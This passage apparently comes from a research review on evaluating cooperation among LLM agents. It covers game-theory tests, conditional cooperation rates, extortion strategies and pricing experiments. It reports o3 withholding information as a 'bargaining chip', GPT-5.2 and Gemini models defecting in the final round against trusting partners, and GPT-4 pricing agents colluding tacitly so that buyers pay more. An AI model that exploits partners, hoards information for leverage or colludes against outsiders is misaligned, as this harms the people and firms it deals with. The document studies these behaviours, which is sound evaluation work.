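Each round, the agents also wrote strategy notes that the other agents could not see. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3 percent of o3's notes and 8.1 percent of GPT-5-mini's, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote about answering other agents first "to build goodwill".

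The researchers take this as confirmation that the withholding was deliberate. For o3 the evidence is fairly strong, since a model that had lost track of its messages would have little reason to write so much about bargaining. But the prompt required these notes in each answer, and later prompts repeated them, so an early idea about bargaining could easily have persisted. The search also counted every use of the word "leverage", including harmless uses as a verb.

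### Three remedies

The researchers then tried three separate changes. They explicitly instructed agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks immediately. They paid agents a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece sent. And they hid from each agent its own past notes, public system messages and the board showing every agent's revenue. The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

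| Model | Original test | Explicit instructions | Sharing bonus | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

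The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, as one would expect if the model had lacked a motive to share. But explicit instructions alone raised its output by 83 percent without changing anyone's payoffs. The results only partly fit Yadav and colleagues' suggestion that instructions help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack willingness. GPT-5-mini gained more from instructions than from the bonus, even though the automation test had marked it as able but unwilling. Hiding information seemed to hurt Claude Sonnet 4, but its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

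### Whether o3 was really unwilling

Automatic requests were meant to isolate willingness, but the agents still had to submit their own tasks. In that condition, o3 submitted only 42.6 percent of the tasks for which it had every piece, compared with 100 percent when replies were automatic. Failing to submit a finished task costs the agent $10,000 and benefits nobody, so neither selfishness nor bargaining explains it. If o3 had submitted all of them, it would have completed about 73 tasks instead of 31, or 36 percent of the ceiling.

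A likely cause is the volume of messages. Automatic requests fill an agent's history with messages from others, while automatic replies mean it never has to answer anyone. The condition meant to measure competence therefore doesn't test whether an agent can keep up with incoming requests and send the right pieces in the right format. A model that was willing to share but bad at this would get the same scores as an unwilling one.

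o3-mini probably did poorly because it was overwhelmed rather than unwilling to share. It completed half of the possible tasks when agents made their own requests, but only 17.2 percent when the software made the requests. If it had been unwilling to share, it should have done badly in both cases. Phrases about withholding also appeared in only 0.1 percent of its notes, even though it completed an average of just 27 tasks in the runs those notes came from.

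The more detailed measures could help distinguish unwillingness from inability, but the task totals are safer to rely on. The paper gives conflicting detailed figures for the same runs. In one table, o3-mini answers 94.6 percent of requests and submits 95.4 percent of its finished tasks. In another, the figures are 70.5 and 51.4 percent, perhaps because the definitions changed. In a further test with twenty agents, every model's response rate is 85 percent of its ten-agent rate, to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, which separate measurements would almost never produce.

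o3 may also have misunderstood the rules. The prompt never mentions that a sender keeps its copy, and it describes sending as a way to "transfer" information. In one note, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which makes sense only if it expected to lose what it sent. It could have discovered its mistake by checking its own list of information, where pieces remained after it had sent them. The researchers describe the environment as free of financial framing, but the prompt displayed each agent's revenue in dollars, which could easily suggest a contest.

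An agent that believed it would lose what it sent faced a trade-off, so its refusals are weak evidence of how it behaves when it loses nothing by helping. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 shared freely when given the same prompt. When the rules were unclear, o3 tended to assume that information was scarce and to bargain over it, which matters to anyone considering deploying it in a team. It probably did withhold information on purpose, but how much of its shortfall came from this is unknown. Stating in the prompt that senders keep a copy of what they send, limiting the number of requests and submitting finished tasks automatically would give a much better estimate.

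Researchers can also find out what a model can do by asking for it directly. For example, *Capability Is Not Propensity* (Shah, Kartik and Karkar, 2026) compared models' behaviour under favourable instructions with their behaviour when a user pressed for one-sided help, in a small pilot on local politics.

### The harmony game

Researchers can use the harmony game to check whether a high cooperation rate reflects understanding. In this game, each player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other does, and both do best if both cooperate. A player who understands the payoffs and wants points should therefore cooperate every time. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) included a game of this kind under the name "Prisoner's Delight".

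*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) includes a recent version in which a model that cooperates gets 8 points if its partner cooperates and 7 if its partner defects. A model that defects gets 7 points if its partner cooperates and 3 if its partner defects. The models played twenty rounds with scripted partners and also saw information about the partner's reputation and pictures of its facial expressions. These cues can be useful in a prisoner's dilemma, but they should make no difference here because cooperating earns more points whatever the partner does.

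Three older models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60 percent of the time. Their written explanations suggest that they often copied the partner's behaviour or misread the payoffs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote that defecting would guarantee it at least 7 points, but it would have received 3 if its partner also defected. Three newer reasoning models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2) cooperated in every round. Each made 360 decisions over eighteen games.

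A model that always cooperates would also get a perfect score here without looking at the payoffs, so the result is informative only alongside a game that rewards defection. The newer models pass this check. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated in only about 18 percent of rounds against partners that tried to exploit them, so they were telling the two games apart.

The older models' failure is more surprising because every model had answered all the questions correctly in a quiz on the rules. People can also pass such quizzes without understanding the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point to an experiment in which 74 percent of participants got a comprehension question wrong after passing a quiz about the game's incentives. Economists have long disagreed about how much of people's cooperation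 in these games comes from confusion. One way to test this is to have people play with computers, which gain nothing from generosity. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most players in such a test were confused about the payoffs, and attributes most apparent altruism to confusion.

Not all recent models pass. De Melo and colleagues also tested six models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and none cooperated in every round. The researchers warn that the older and newer commercial models differ in training and size as well as in reasoning. The newer ones defected only once when set to think as little as possible, so the improvement probably doesn't depend entirely on long deliberation.

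That one defection may not have been a mistake either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cooperated for four rounds with a partner that kept defecting, and it wrote that it would defect to push the partner to change course, acknowledging that it might get only 3 points. If a single round of punishment had worked, the model would have lost 4 points once and gained 1 point in each of the fifteen remaining rounds. An occasional defection in a repeated harmony game can therefore be a strategy, but a 40 percent defection rate is much harder to justify.

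Confusion is a weaker explanation for GPT-4o's cooperation in CoopEval, where it was the only model that often cooperated in single-round games. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues gave a slightly later version of GPT-4o a single-round harmony game, and its cooperation stayed high. The model could apparently find the best option in a simple setting but missed it when it also had to consider a partner's history, reputation and face. CoopEval's single-round games had none of these distractions.

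### Cooperation that does not depend on the payoffs

A cooperation rate of about 50 percent can come from a model that ignores the payoffs, as well as from a cautious one that cooperates with some partners and not with others. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small open models play a ten-round harmony game in which cooperating always earned more (5 or 3 points) than defecting (1 or 0). Both agents switched between cooperating and defecting every round in 591 of 600 pairs running Qwen 2.5 7B and in 498 of 600 pairs running Granite 3.3 8B.

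Most of these pairs switched in step, so they averaged 2.5 points a round out of a possible 5. The two models switched almost as regularly in the other games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Any agent that alternates for ten rounds has a cooperation rate of 50 percent, whatever the payoffs are. When Lorè and colleagues let the agents exchange a one-sentence message before each round, the switching fell sharply and cooperation rose, so the models were not simply incapable of sticking with the better option.

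A model that cooperates in every round may be reacting to the wording of its options. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had copies of a model play fifty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with each other. Llama 3 70B and two large Qwen 2.5 models cooperated in every round when the options were named "Cooperate" and "Defect". They still cooperated in at least 89 percent of rounds when the researchers removed the game's name and changed the payoff numbers but kept the same incentives. When the researchers renamed the options "Circle" and "Square", cooperation fell to between 36 and 52 percent. In six randomly generated social dilemmas with these neutral names, cooperation ranged from 0 to 39 percent.

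Cooperating with a copy of oneself for fifty rounds can be sensible, so the original cooperation rate of 100 percent did not by itself show a lack of understanding. But a player that was weighing the payoffs would not change its behaviour because the options had different names. These are older models, and newer ones may depend less on such words. Affonso's neutral labels avoided the problem. If a test names its options "cooperate" and "defect", running it again with neutral names is an easy way to find out how much of the score comes from the words.

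## Telling cooperation from exploitation

An agent that understands its payoffs and is willing to cooperate can still serve its firm or its partners badly. It may keep cooperating with a supplier's agent that cheats it every month. Or it may cooperate only until the month when cheating is most profitable, which hurts its partners more than its firm. Both agents can have the same cooperation rate as one that does neither. To tell them apart, researchers look at what the partner did before each decision and how many rounds were left.

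### Three agents and two partners

Suppose three agents each play two ten-round matches of the prisoner's dilemma, one with a partner that always cooperates and one with a partner that always defects. The payoffs are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the agents know the number of rounds in advance. The first agent always cooperates. The second plays tit-for-tat. The third, a late defector, plays tit-for-tat for nine rounds and then defects in the tenth regardless of what its partner has done. Scores list the agent's points first.

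| Agent | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Cooperates 10 times, 30–30 | Cooperates 10 times, 0–50 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates 10 times, 30–30 | Cooperates once, 9–14 |
| Late defector | Cooperates 9 times, 32–27 | Cooperates once, 9–14 |

Telling all three agents apart requires both partners. With the cooperative partner, tit-for-tat and constant cooperation produce identical matches. The late defector cooperates almost as often, but finishes five points ahead of a partner that never harmed it. With the defecting partner, constant cooperation gives its partner 50 points, while the late defector looks the same as tit-for-tat because both have stopped cooperating by round ten.

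Averaged over the two matches, the agent that is easiest to exploit cooperates in 100 percent of rounds, tit-for-tat in 55 percent and the late defector in 50 percent. An agent that chose by coin toss every round would also average about 50 percent.

### Rates that depend on the partner's last move

Four conditional rates are more informative than the average:

- The reciprocation rate is how often an agent cooperates when its partner has just cooperated.
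- The unprovoked defection rate is how often it defects in that situation, so the two add up to 100 percent.
- The forgiveness rate is how often it cooperates when its partner has just defected.
- The retaliation rate is how often it defects in that situation, so these two also add up to 100 percent.

An agent's average cooperation follows from two of these rates and from *c*, the share of rounds in which its partner cooperates:

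average cooperation = (reciprocation rate × *c*) + (forgiveness rate × (1 − *c*))

Affonso calculated both rates for all 25 models, pooling the ten cooperation games and all of each model's partners. Claude Opus 4.6 had a reciprocation rate of 92.8 percent and a forgiveness rate of 4.5 percent. With these rates, the formula gives an average cooperation rate of about 22 percent if its partner cooperates in 20 percent of rounds and about 75 percent if its partner cooperates in 80 percent, even though the model responds in the same way in both cases.

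The formula leaves out the opening round, when there is no earlier move to respond to. Opus 4.6 always cooperated in that round, and its partners actually cooperated about 72 percent of the time. With both facts included, the formula gives a cooperation rate of 71.6 percent for a whole match, close to Affonso's figure of 71.5 percent.

Two models in the study cooperated at similar average rates but responded quite differently to their partners' moves. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8 percent of decisions and Ministral 14B, a small model from Mistral, in 37.5 percent. Both played against the same set of models and fixed strategies. Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68.5 percent of the time after its partner cooperated and 5.1 percent after its partner defected. Ministral did so 48.3 and 24.1 percent of the time, so its partners had much less to lose by defecting.

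The difference can be expressed in points. A partner that always cooperates gets 3 points when the agent cooperates and 0 when it defects, while a partner that always defects gets 5 when the agent cooperates and 1 when it defects. The table applies these payoffs to each model's two rates, ignoring the opening round.

| Model | Reciprocation | Forgiveness | Points per round for a constant cooperator | Points per round for a constant defector |
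|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 2.78 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2.51 | 1.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 2.17 | 1.06 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 5.1% | 2.06 | 1.20 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% | 2.02 | 1.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 1.52 | 1.91 |
| Ministral 14B | 48.3% | 24.1% | 1.45 | 1.96 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 0.43 | 1.89 |
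| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.06 | 1.04 |

To score the most points, a partner should cooperate with Haiku 4.5 and defect against Ministral. Defecting is also the better reply to GPT-5 Nano, but for a different reason, which is that a defector earns almost nothing against it and a cooperator earns even less. The last column is a simple measure of exploitability, but it is rough here because Affonso's rates come from ten games, not all of which have these payoffs.

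Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation. Affonso knows of no standard strategy that behaves this way, and points out that a partner could learn to defect to get more cooperation from it.

### Affonso's behavioural types

Affonso sorts the models into types by these two rates. "Strict reciprocators" cooperate more than 60 percent of the time after their partner cooperates and less than 10 percent after it defects. This group includes the Claude models, and Affonso compares it to tit-for-tat. "Grudge-holders" also cooperate more than 60 percent of the time after their partner cooperates, but do so less than 3 percent of the time after it defects. Affonso puts the Gemini 3 models in this group and compares them to grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its partner first defects and then defects for the rest of the match. "Unconditional defectors",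 such as GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 Mini, rarely cooperate after either move. Moderate and weak reciprocators fall in between, and Llama 3.3 70B is the only "anti-reciprocator".

The distinction between strict reciprocators and grudge-holders is shaky. Gemini 3 Pro forgave in about 5 of 181 decisions (2.8 percent) and Claude Opus 4.5 in about 7 of 172 (4.1 percent), a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4.1 forgave only 1.5 percent of the time, which should make it a grudge-holder, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

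A more basic problem is that a low forgiveness rate can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger. Tit-for-tat also has a forgiveness rate of zero, because it always defects after a defection. The two strategies differ in what they do when a partner defects and then goes back to cooperating. If a partner defects in round one and cooperates in the other nine, tit-for-tat defects in round two and cooperates from round three on, so it reciprocates in 8 rounds out of 8. Grim trigger never cooperates again, so it reciprocates in 0 out of 8. Its defections in those eight rounds count as unprovoked, although the partner's defection in round one provoked them. With a partner that never defects, grim trigger's reciprocation rate would be 100 percent.

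These rates therefore depend on the partner too, though less than the overall average does. A tester can reduce the problem by choosing a suitable partner for each rate. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, which studied whether a more agreeable model is also easier to exploit. They measured unprovoked defection, which they call "troublemaking", only with a partner that always cooperated and so never provoked the model. They measured exploitability as the share of rounds in which the model cooperated with a partner that always defected.

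Ong and colleagues also define the forgiveness rate differently from Affonso. Theirs is how often the model cooperates after a partner has defected and then cooperated again, a situation in which tit-for-tat cooperates and grim trigger defects. Affonso counts cooperating straight after a defection as forgiveness, whereas Ong and colleagues count it as exploitability if the partner never stops defecting. Anyone comparing forgiveness rates between studies should check which definition each uses.

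### The last round

Affonso's models were given the number of rounds, so they could work out when a partner could no longer retaliate. The table gives the share of matches in which some of the stronger models cooperated at the start and at the end.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
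| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |

Much of the fall in cooperation between rounds one and nine is probably retaliation, because many of the fixed strategies defect. The change between round nine and round ten, the last, is more revealing. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 played the last round like any other, while the two Gemini models and GPT-4.1 stopped cooperating almost completely. Studies that Affonso cites found that people cooperate in about 10 to 20 percent of last rounds.

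Affonso suggests that the newer Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, while the Gemini models build up trust in order to exploit it at the end. The Gemini result fits that account, but it also fits a model that plays each round for its own benefit and recognizes that no round follows the tenth. Affonso accepts that the Claude models may just not have applied backward induction, which would produce the same figures as choosing not to take advantage of the last round.

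Defections in the last round also distort the reciprocation rates. Gemini 3 Pro played 61 of these matches and defected about 83 times after a partner had cooperated. If its partners cooperated in round nine as often as in other rounds, about 41 of those defections came in round ten, so about half of the behaviour that might suggest a grudge is a last-round effect. Without those 41 defections, its reciprocation rate would be about 87 percent instead of 77.5, close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 88.7 percent.

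In these games, a late defector gains only two points and its partner loses three. The harm could be far greater if the stakes grow over time. If the tenth round counted ten times as much as the others, the late defector would get 50 points from it instead of 30, and its partner would get nothing instead of 30. The late defector's cooperation rate would still be 90 percent. Similarly, a purchasing agent that honours eleven small monthly orders and then cheats on a very large twelfth one is a bad partner, despite its good record up to that point.

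### Extortion

An agent can also exploit its partner throughout a match while cooperating most of the time. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), Press and Dyson proved that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. A player using one needs to remember only the previous round, because the strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

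The relation is a straight line:

partner's average − *l* = *s* × (own average − *l*)

The baseline *l* is what two players using the strategy would earn from each other. The slope *s*, between 0 and 1, determines how closely the partner's score follows the player's own. An extortionate strategy sets the baseline at the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1 point here. With a slope of one third, the extortioner earns three points above 1 for every point above 1 that its partner earns. A generous strategy sets the baseline at the payoff for mutual cooperation, which is 3 points. With the same slope, the generous player falls short of 3 by three times as much as its partner does. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) describes generous strategies as rewarding cooperation but punishing defection only mildly.

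*Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) used strategies of both kinds with a slope of one third. These are the probabilities that each strategy cooperates in the next round.

| Previous round | Extortionate | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69% | 100% |
| Only the partner defected | 0% | 18% |
| Only the strategy defected | 54% | 100% |
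| Both defected | 0% | 36% |

Against a partner that always cooperates, the extortionate strategy cooperates in about 64 percent of rounds. It averages 3.73 points a round and its partner 1.91, so its surplus over 1 point is three times as large as its partner's. If the partner always defected instead, both would get 1 point a round, so a partner that cares only about its own points does better by cooperating.

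Against a partner that always defects, the generous strategy cooperates in about 31 percent of rounds. It averages 0.69 points per round, and the defector averages 2.23. The defector outscores the generous player but would have earned 3 points per round by cooperating. A defector gains by exploiting a player that always cooperates, because it earns 5 points per round instead of 3.

In these two matches the extortioner's cooperation rate is twice the generous player's. Affonso's two rates would not identify the extortioner either. After its partner cooperates, it cooperates between 54 and 69 percent of the time, depending on its own last move, and after its partner defects it never does. In a typical match, that could easily place it among the reciprocators, with figures much like those of GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nothing suggests that those two models were extorting their partners, but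 to rule it out a tester would need to split the rates further, for instance by checking what an agent does after both sides have cooperated. Tit-for-tat always cooperates again, while this extortioner defects 31 percent of the time.

The definition of an extortionate strategy requires an exact algebraic relation between probabilities, and real matches are too short to give those probabilities exactly. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* therefore looks for ways to recognise extortion from how a player behaves. As Hilbe and colleagues observe, no single selfish move makes a player an extortioner, since the pattern emerges only over many rounds.

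People respond to exploitation even though it is hard to see. Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students each play 60 rounds with a computer program, without telling them what they were playing against. The students cooperated in 67.7 percent of rounds with generous programs but only 34.2 percent with extortionate ones, although both kinds gave them similar financial reasons to cooperate. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. Against the harsher extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 percentage points less lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

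Extortion can still succeed if the victims have time to learn and don't expect fairness. In another laboratory study, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the games were longer and people knew they were playing a computer. They ended up cooperating about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortioners earned more than they would have from mutual cooperation. This is worrying for language-model agents, because people will often know they are dealing with a machine.

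### How recent models treat extortionate and generous partners

In the twenty-round games of de Melo and colleagues, scripted partners followed either an extortionate or a generous zero-determinant strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector got 7 points, two cooperators got 5 each, two defectors got 3 each and a lone cooperator got 2. The prompt described the choice as an investment in a green or a blue project, and the partner as a person from an online pool.

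Before each match, the model read that a questionnaire had shown its partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about the partner. The two strategies, three reputations and three patterns of facial expression made 18 conditions, and each newer model played ten matches in each. The partner's facial expressions had little overall effect on how much the newer models cooperated.

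Taken together, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 cooperated in 91.2 percent of rounds with generous partners and 17.7 percent with extortionate ones. Since an extortionate strategy rewards its partner for cooperating, the models may have given up points by resisting it, as the students did. But the scripts did not adapt, so the experiment can't show whether resisting would have made a real extortioner change course.

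A partner's reputation affected the models' cooperation less than its behaviour did, and a bad reputation had more effect than a good one. The models cooperated in 61.9 percent of rounds with partners described as cooperative and 41.5 percent with those described as competitive. The overall average implies about 60 percent when the reputation was unknown, so a good reputation added very little. Even against extortioners with good reputations, the models' play fitted tit-for-tat best, so the reputation did not protect extortioners for long.

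A bad reputation sometimes harmed partners who did not deserve it. When a generous partner was described as competitive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically defected at first but quickly switched to cooperating. In one match, it wrote that it had exploited the partner and now wanted to offer an "olive branch". Some models with downloadable weights were much slower to start cooperating. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated little with partners who had a bad reputation, even when those partners were generous.

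The three newer commercial models had almost the same overall cooperation rate (56.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54.4 percent for GPT-5.2 and 52.3 percent for Gemini 3 Flash). But they behaved completely differently in the last round with generous partners.

| Partner's reputation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Cooperated in 30 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
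| Unknown | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Competitive | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

GPT-5.2 defected in the last round, when defecting gives the higher payoff because no rounds follow. It was not defending itself against an expected betrayal, since just before that round its average estimate that a partner with a good reputation would cooperate was about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

De Melo and colleagues warn that someone who knows which model is behind an agent could use that knowledge to time a defection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would be the easiest target, because a partner that has cooperated for nineteen rounds can count on it to cooperate in the twentieth. GPT-5.2 would be the most dangerous partner in that last round. Both weaknesses disappear if neither side knows which round is the last.

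Gemini 3 Flash is less predictable. Affonso found that its cooperation fell sharply in the last round, but here it cooperated with generous partners in 55 of 90 last rounds. The two tests differ in many ways, including what the model knew about its partner.

### Punishment and generosity

A defection that punishes can look the same as one that exploits. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments in which older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against classic strategies and one another. In their prisoner's dilemma, the models had the probability that a match would end after each round, but not its length. They quote an explanation that a Gemini model gave in the fourth round of a match against a generous version of tit-for-tat. According to the explanation, the opponent had defected twice and cooperated once and would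 probably defect again, so the model should defect too.

But this opponent always starts by cooperating and defects only after the other player has defected, so its two defections must have been replies to Gemini's defections in rounds one and two. Gemini treated a punishment it had provoked as a sign of its opponent's character. An observer who saw only rounds two and three could make the same mistake, so any judgement about who is exploiting whom has to start from the first defection.

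Even the first defection can be ambiguous if agents sometimes make moves by mistake. If an agent means to order modestly but submits the wrong quantity, its partner sees a defection. Forgiving an occasional defection prevents long cycles of retaliation over such errors. The generous tit-for-tat in these tournaments cooperated after one defection in ten.

Agents that forgive too readily can be exploited. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even in hostile settings, which was "catastrophic" for them. Claude 3 Haiku was even more forgiving, but it outperformed OpenAI's model when the two played each other. All these models are now old, and the results are mainly useful as evidence that being very forgiving can either hurt an agent or do it no harm, depending on its opponents.

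How much an agent can safely forgive depends on the payoffs. Take an agent that always cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability *f*. A constant cooperator earns 3 points a round against it. A constant defector earns 5 points when forgiven and 1 when not, or 1 + 4*f* on average, so constant defection earns more only if *f* is above one half. In practice *f* should be well below that, because many agents sometimes fail to return cooperation, which makes cooperating with them less rewarding.

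This calculation assumes that the partner wants as many points as possible. A rival firm may care more about outscoring the agent. It would earn less by constantly defecting against a generous agent than by cooperating, but it would end up with more than three times the generous agent's points. Generosity does not deter such a partner, and neither a cooperation rate nor a forgiveness rate shows whether the partner has that goal.

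### What behaviour and stated reasons reveal about intent

One response to these difficulties is to define intention by behaviour. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, use "behavioural intention" to mean a rule that takes the history of a game and gives the next move. They trained classifiers on simulated matches played by four standard strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift (repeating the last move after a good result and changing it after a bad one). They then used the best classifier to identify which strategy a language model's moves most resembled. They state that such behaviour does not reflect genuine intentions or goals.

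This definition is enough for many purposes, since a firm mostly wants to know what its partner's agent will do next. But a classifier can recognise only the strategies it has been trained on, and none of these four involves cooperating until the last round and then defecting. De Melo and colleagues found the same limit with a similar method. When GPT-5.2 played with generous partners of good or unknown reputation, the strategy that best fitted it was usually "always cooperate", although it cooperated for only the first nineteen rounds and always defected in the twentieth and last.

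A classifier also cannot separate strategies that make the same moves. A generous partner never defects as long as the model cooperates, so constant cooperation and tit-for-tat look identical. To separate them, a tester has to make the partner defect. If the partner defects once and then cooperates steadily, the tester can also distinguish both strategies from grim trigger. A tester can expose a late defector by using a cooperative partner and announcing the last round. No set of tests can rule out that an agent is waiting to defect until the payoff is larger than any tester has offered.

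The reasons that models give can fill some of these gaps. Suppose two agents both cooperate for nine rounds, but one writes that it values a fair outcome and the other that it will defect in round ten. If the second then defects, its earlier remark is good evidence of a plan. Affonso counted words in the models' explanations and found that the Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation until round nine, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect" in round ten. But a model would use those words to explain a defection whether or not it had planned it, so evidence of a plan would have to come from remarks in earlier rounds about what the model intended to do at the end.

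Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the reasoning in nearly 32,000 explanations drove the models' decisions. They say the models could not have found the right move by remembering published tournaments, because the opponents and the length of each match were uncertain. That makes pure memorisation unlikely, but the models could still have chosen first and explained afterwards. De Melo and colleagues accept that their models' explanations may be rationalisations of this kind.

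A model's stated reasons are most useful when they include a testable prediction. After an extortionate partner defected in the first round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that it would defect in round two, then cooperate again in round three if the partner cooperated in round two. A tester can have the partner cooperate in round two and check whether the model follows this plan. If it does so repeatedly, the explanation has helped to predict the model's behaviour, whether or not it describes how the model made its choice.

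## Cooperation that harms people outside the group

Two agents can treat each other fairly while their cooperation harms someone else. In the standard example, sellers keep their prices high together, so buyers pay more. Economists call this collusion, and they call a group of firms that agrees to do it a cartel. A test that counts only the sellers' payoffs will score collusion as excellent cooperation.

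### Two sellers and a hundred buyers

Suppose two agents sell the same part, which costs their firms $2 to make. A hundred buyers want one part each. Sixty would pay up to $8 and the other forty up to $5. Each seller charges either $4 or $7. Buyers choose the cheaper seller, or split evenly if the prices are equal. A buyer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price.

| Prices | Sellers' profits | Buyers' gain | Total without buyers | Total with buyers |
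|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $7 | $150 and $150 | $60 | $300 | $360 |
| One charges $7, one $4 | $0 and $200 | $280 | $200 | $480 |
| Both charge $4 | $100 and $100 | $280 | $200 | $480 |

The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma in which charging $7 is cooperation and charging $4 is defection. When both raise their price from $4 to $7, they gain $100 in total and the buyers lose $220. The $120 difference comes from forty sales that no longer happen, each worth $3 more to the buyer than the part cost to make.

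On CoopEval's scale from 0 to 1, the pair charging $7 scores 1 and the pair charging $4 scores 0. When the total includes the buyers, the $7 pair achieves 75 percent of the best possible total and the $4 pair achieves 100 percent. Which price counts as cooperative therefore depends on whether the group includes the buyers.

Existing benchmarks contain games like this. CoopEval's traveler's dilemma, for example, rewards two sellers for keeping prices high but includes no buyers. Tewolde and colleagues themselves warn that mutually beneficial outcomes, such as collusion, can be undesirable for society when the agents disregard everyone else.

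### Sellers that cannot exchange messages

Language models can set high prices without agreeing to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents had no other contact. Their prompt contained the instruction to "maximize the user's profit in the long run" and did not mention working with the competitor.

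The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs of each. One added an instruction not to undermine profitability. The other added a statement that charging less than the competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level (the single-period Nash equilibrium). The first version led to higher prices, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and to profits close to the maximum. A user could easily write either sentence without expecting it to affect what customers pay.

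Under the study's demand formula, a product that costs 1 to make has a competitive price of about 1.47 and a monopoly price of about 1.92. Moving from the competitive price to the monopoly price would raise the firms' combined profit by about 23 per period and cost buyers about 39.

The agents tended to lower their prices after a competitor's cut and raise them after an increase, and the response faded over several periods. This is reciprocity, which is scored favorably in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Concern about price wars also affected the agents' prices. Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and found that the agent then set substantially higher prices. The notes therefore influenced the decisions, which most studies of models' stated reasons cannot establish.

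GPT-4 is now an old model, but the August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results hold with GPT-5.2. Another early experiment, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), gave the agents several products to sell, and they divided the markets among themselves.

### Sellers that can exchange messages

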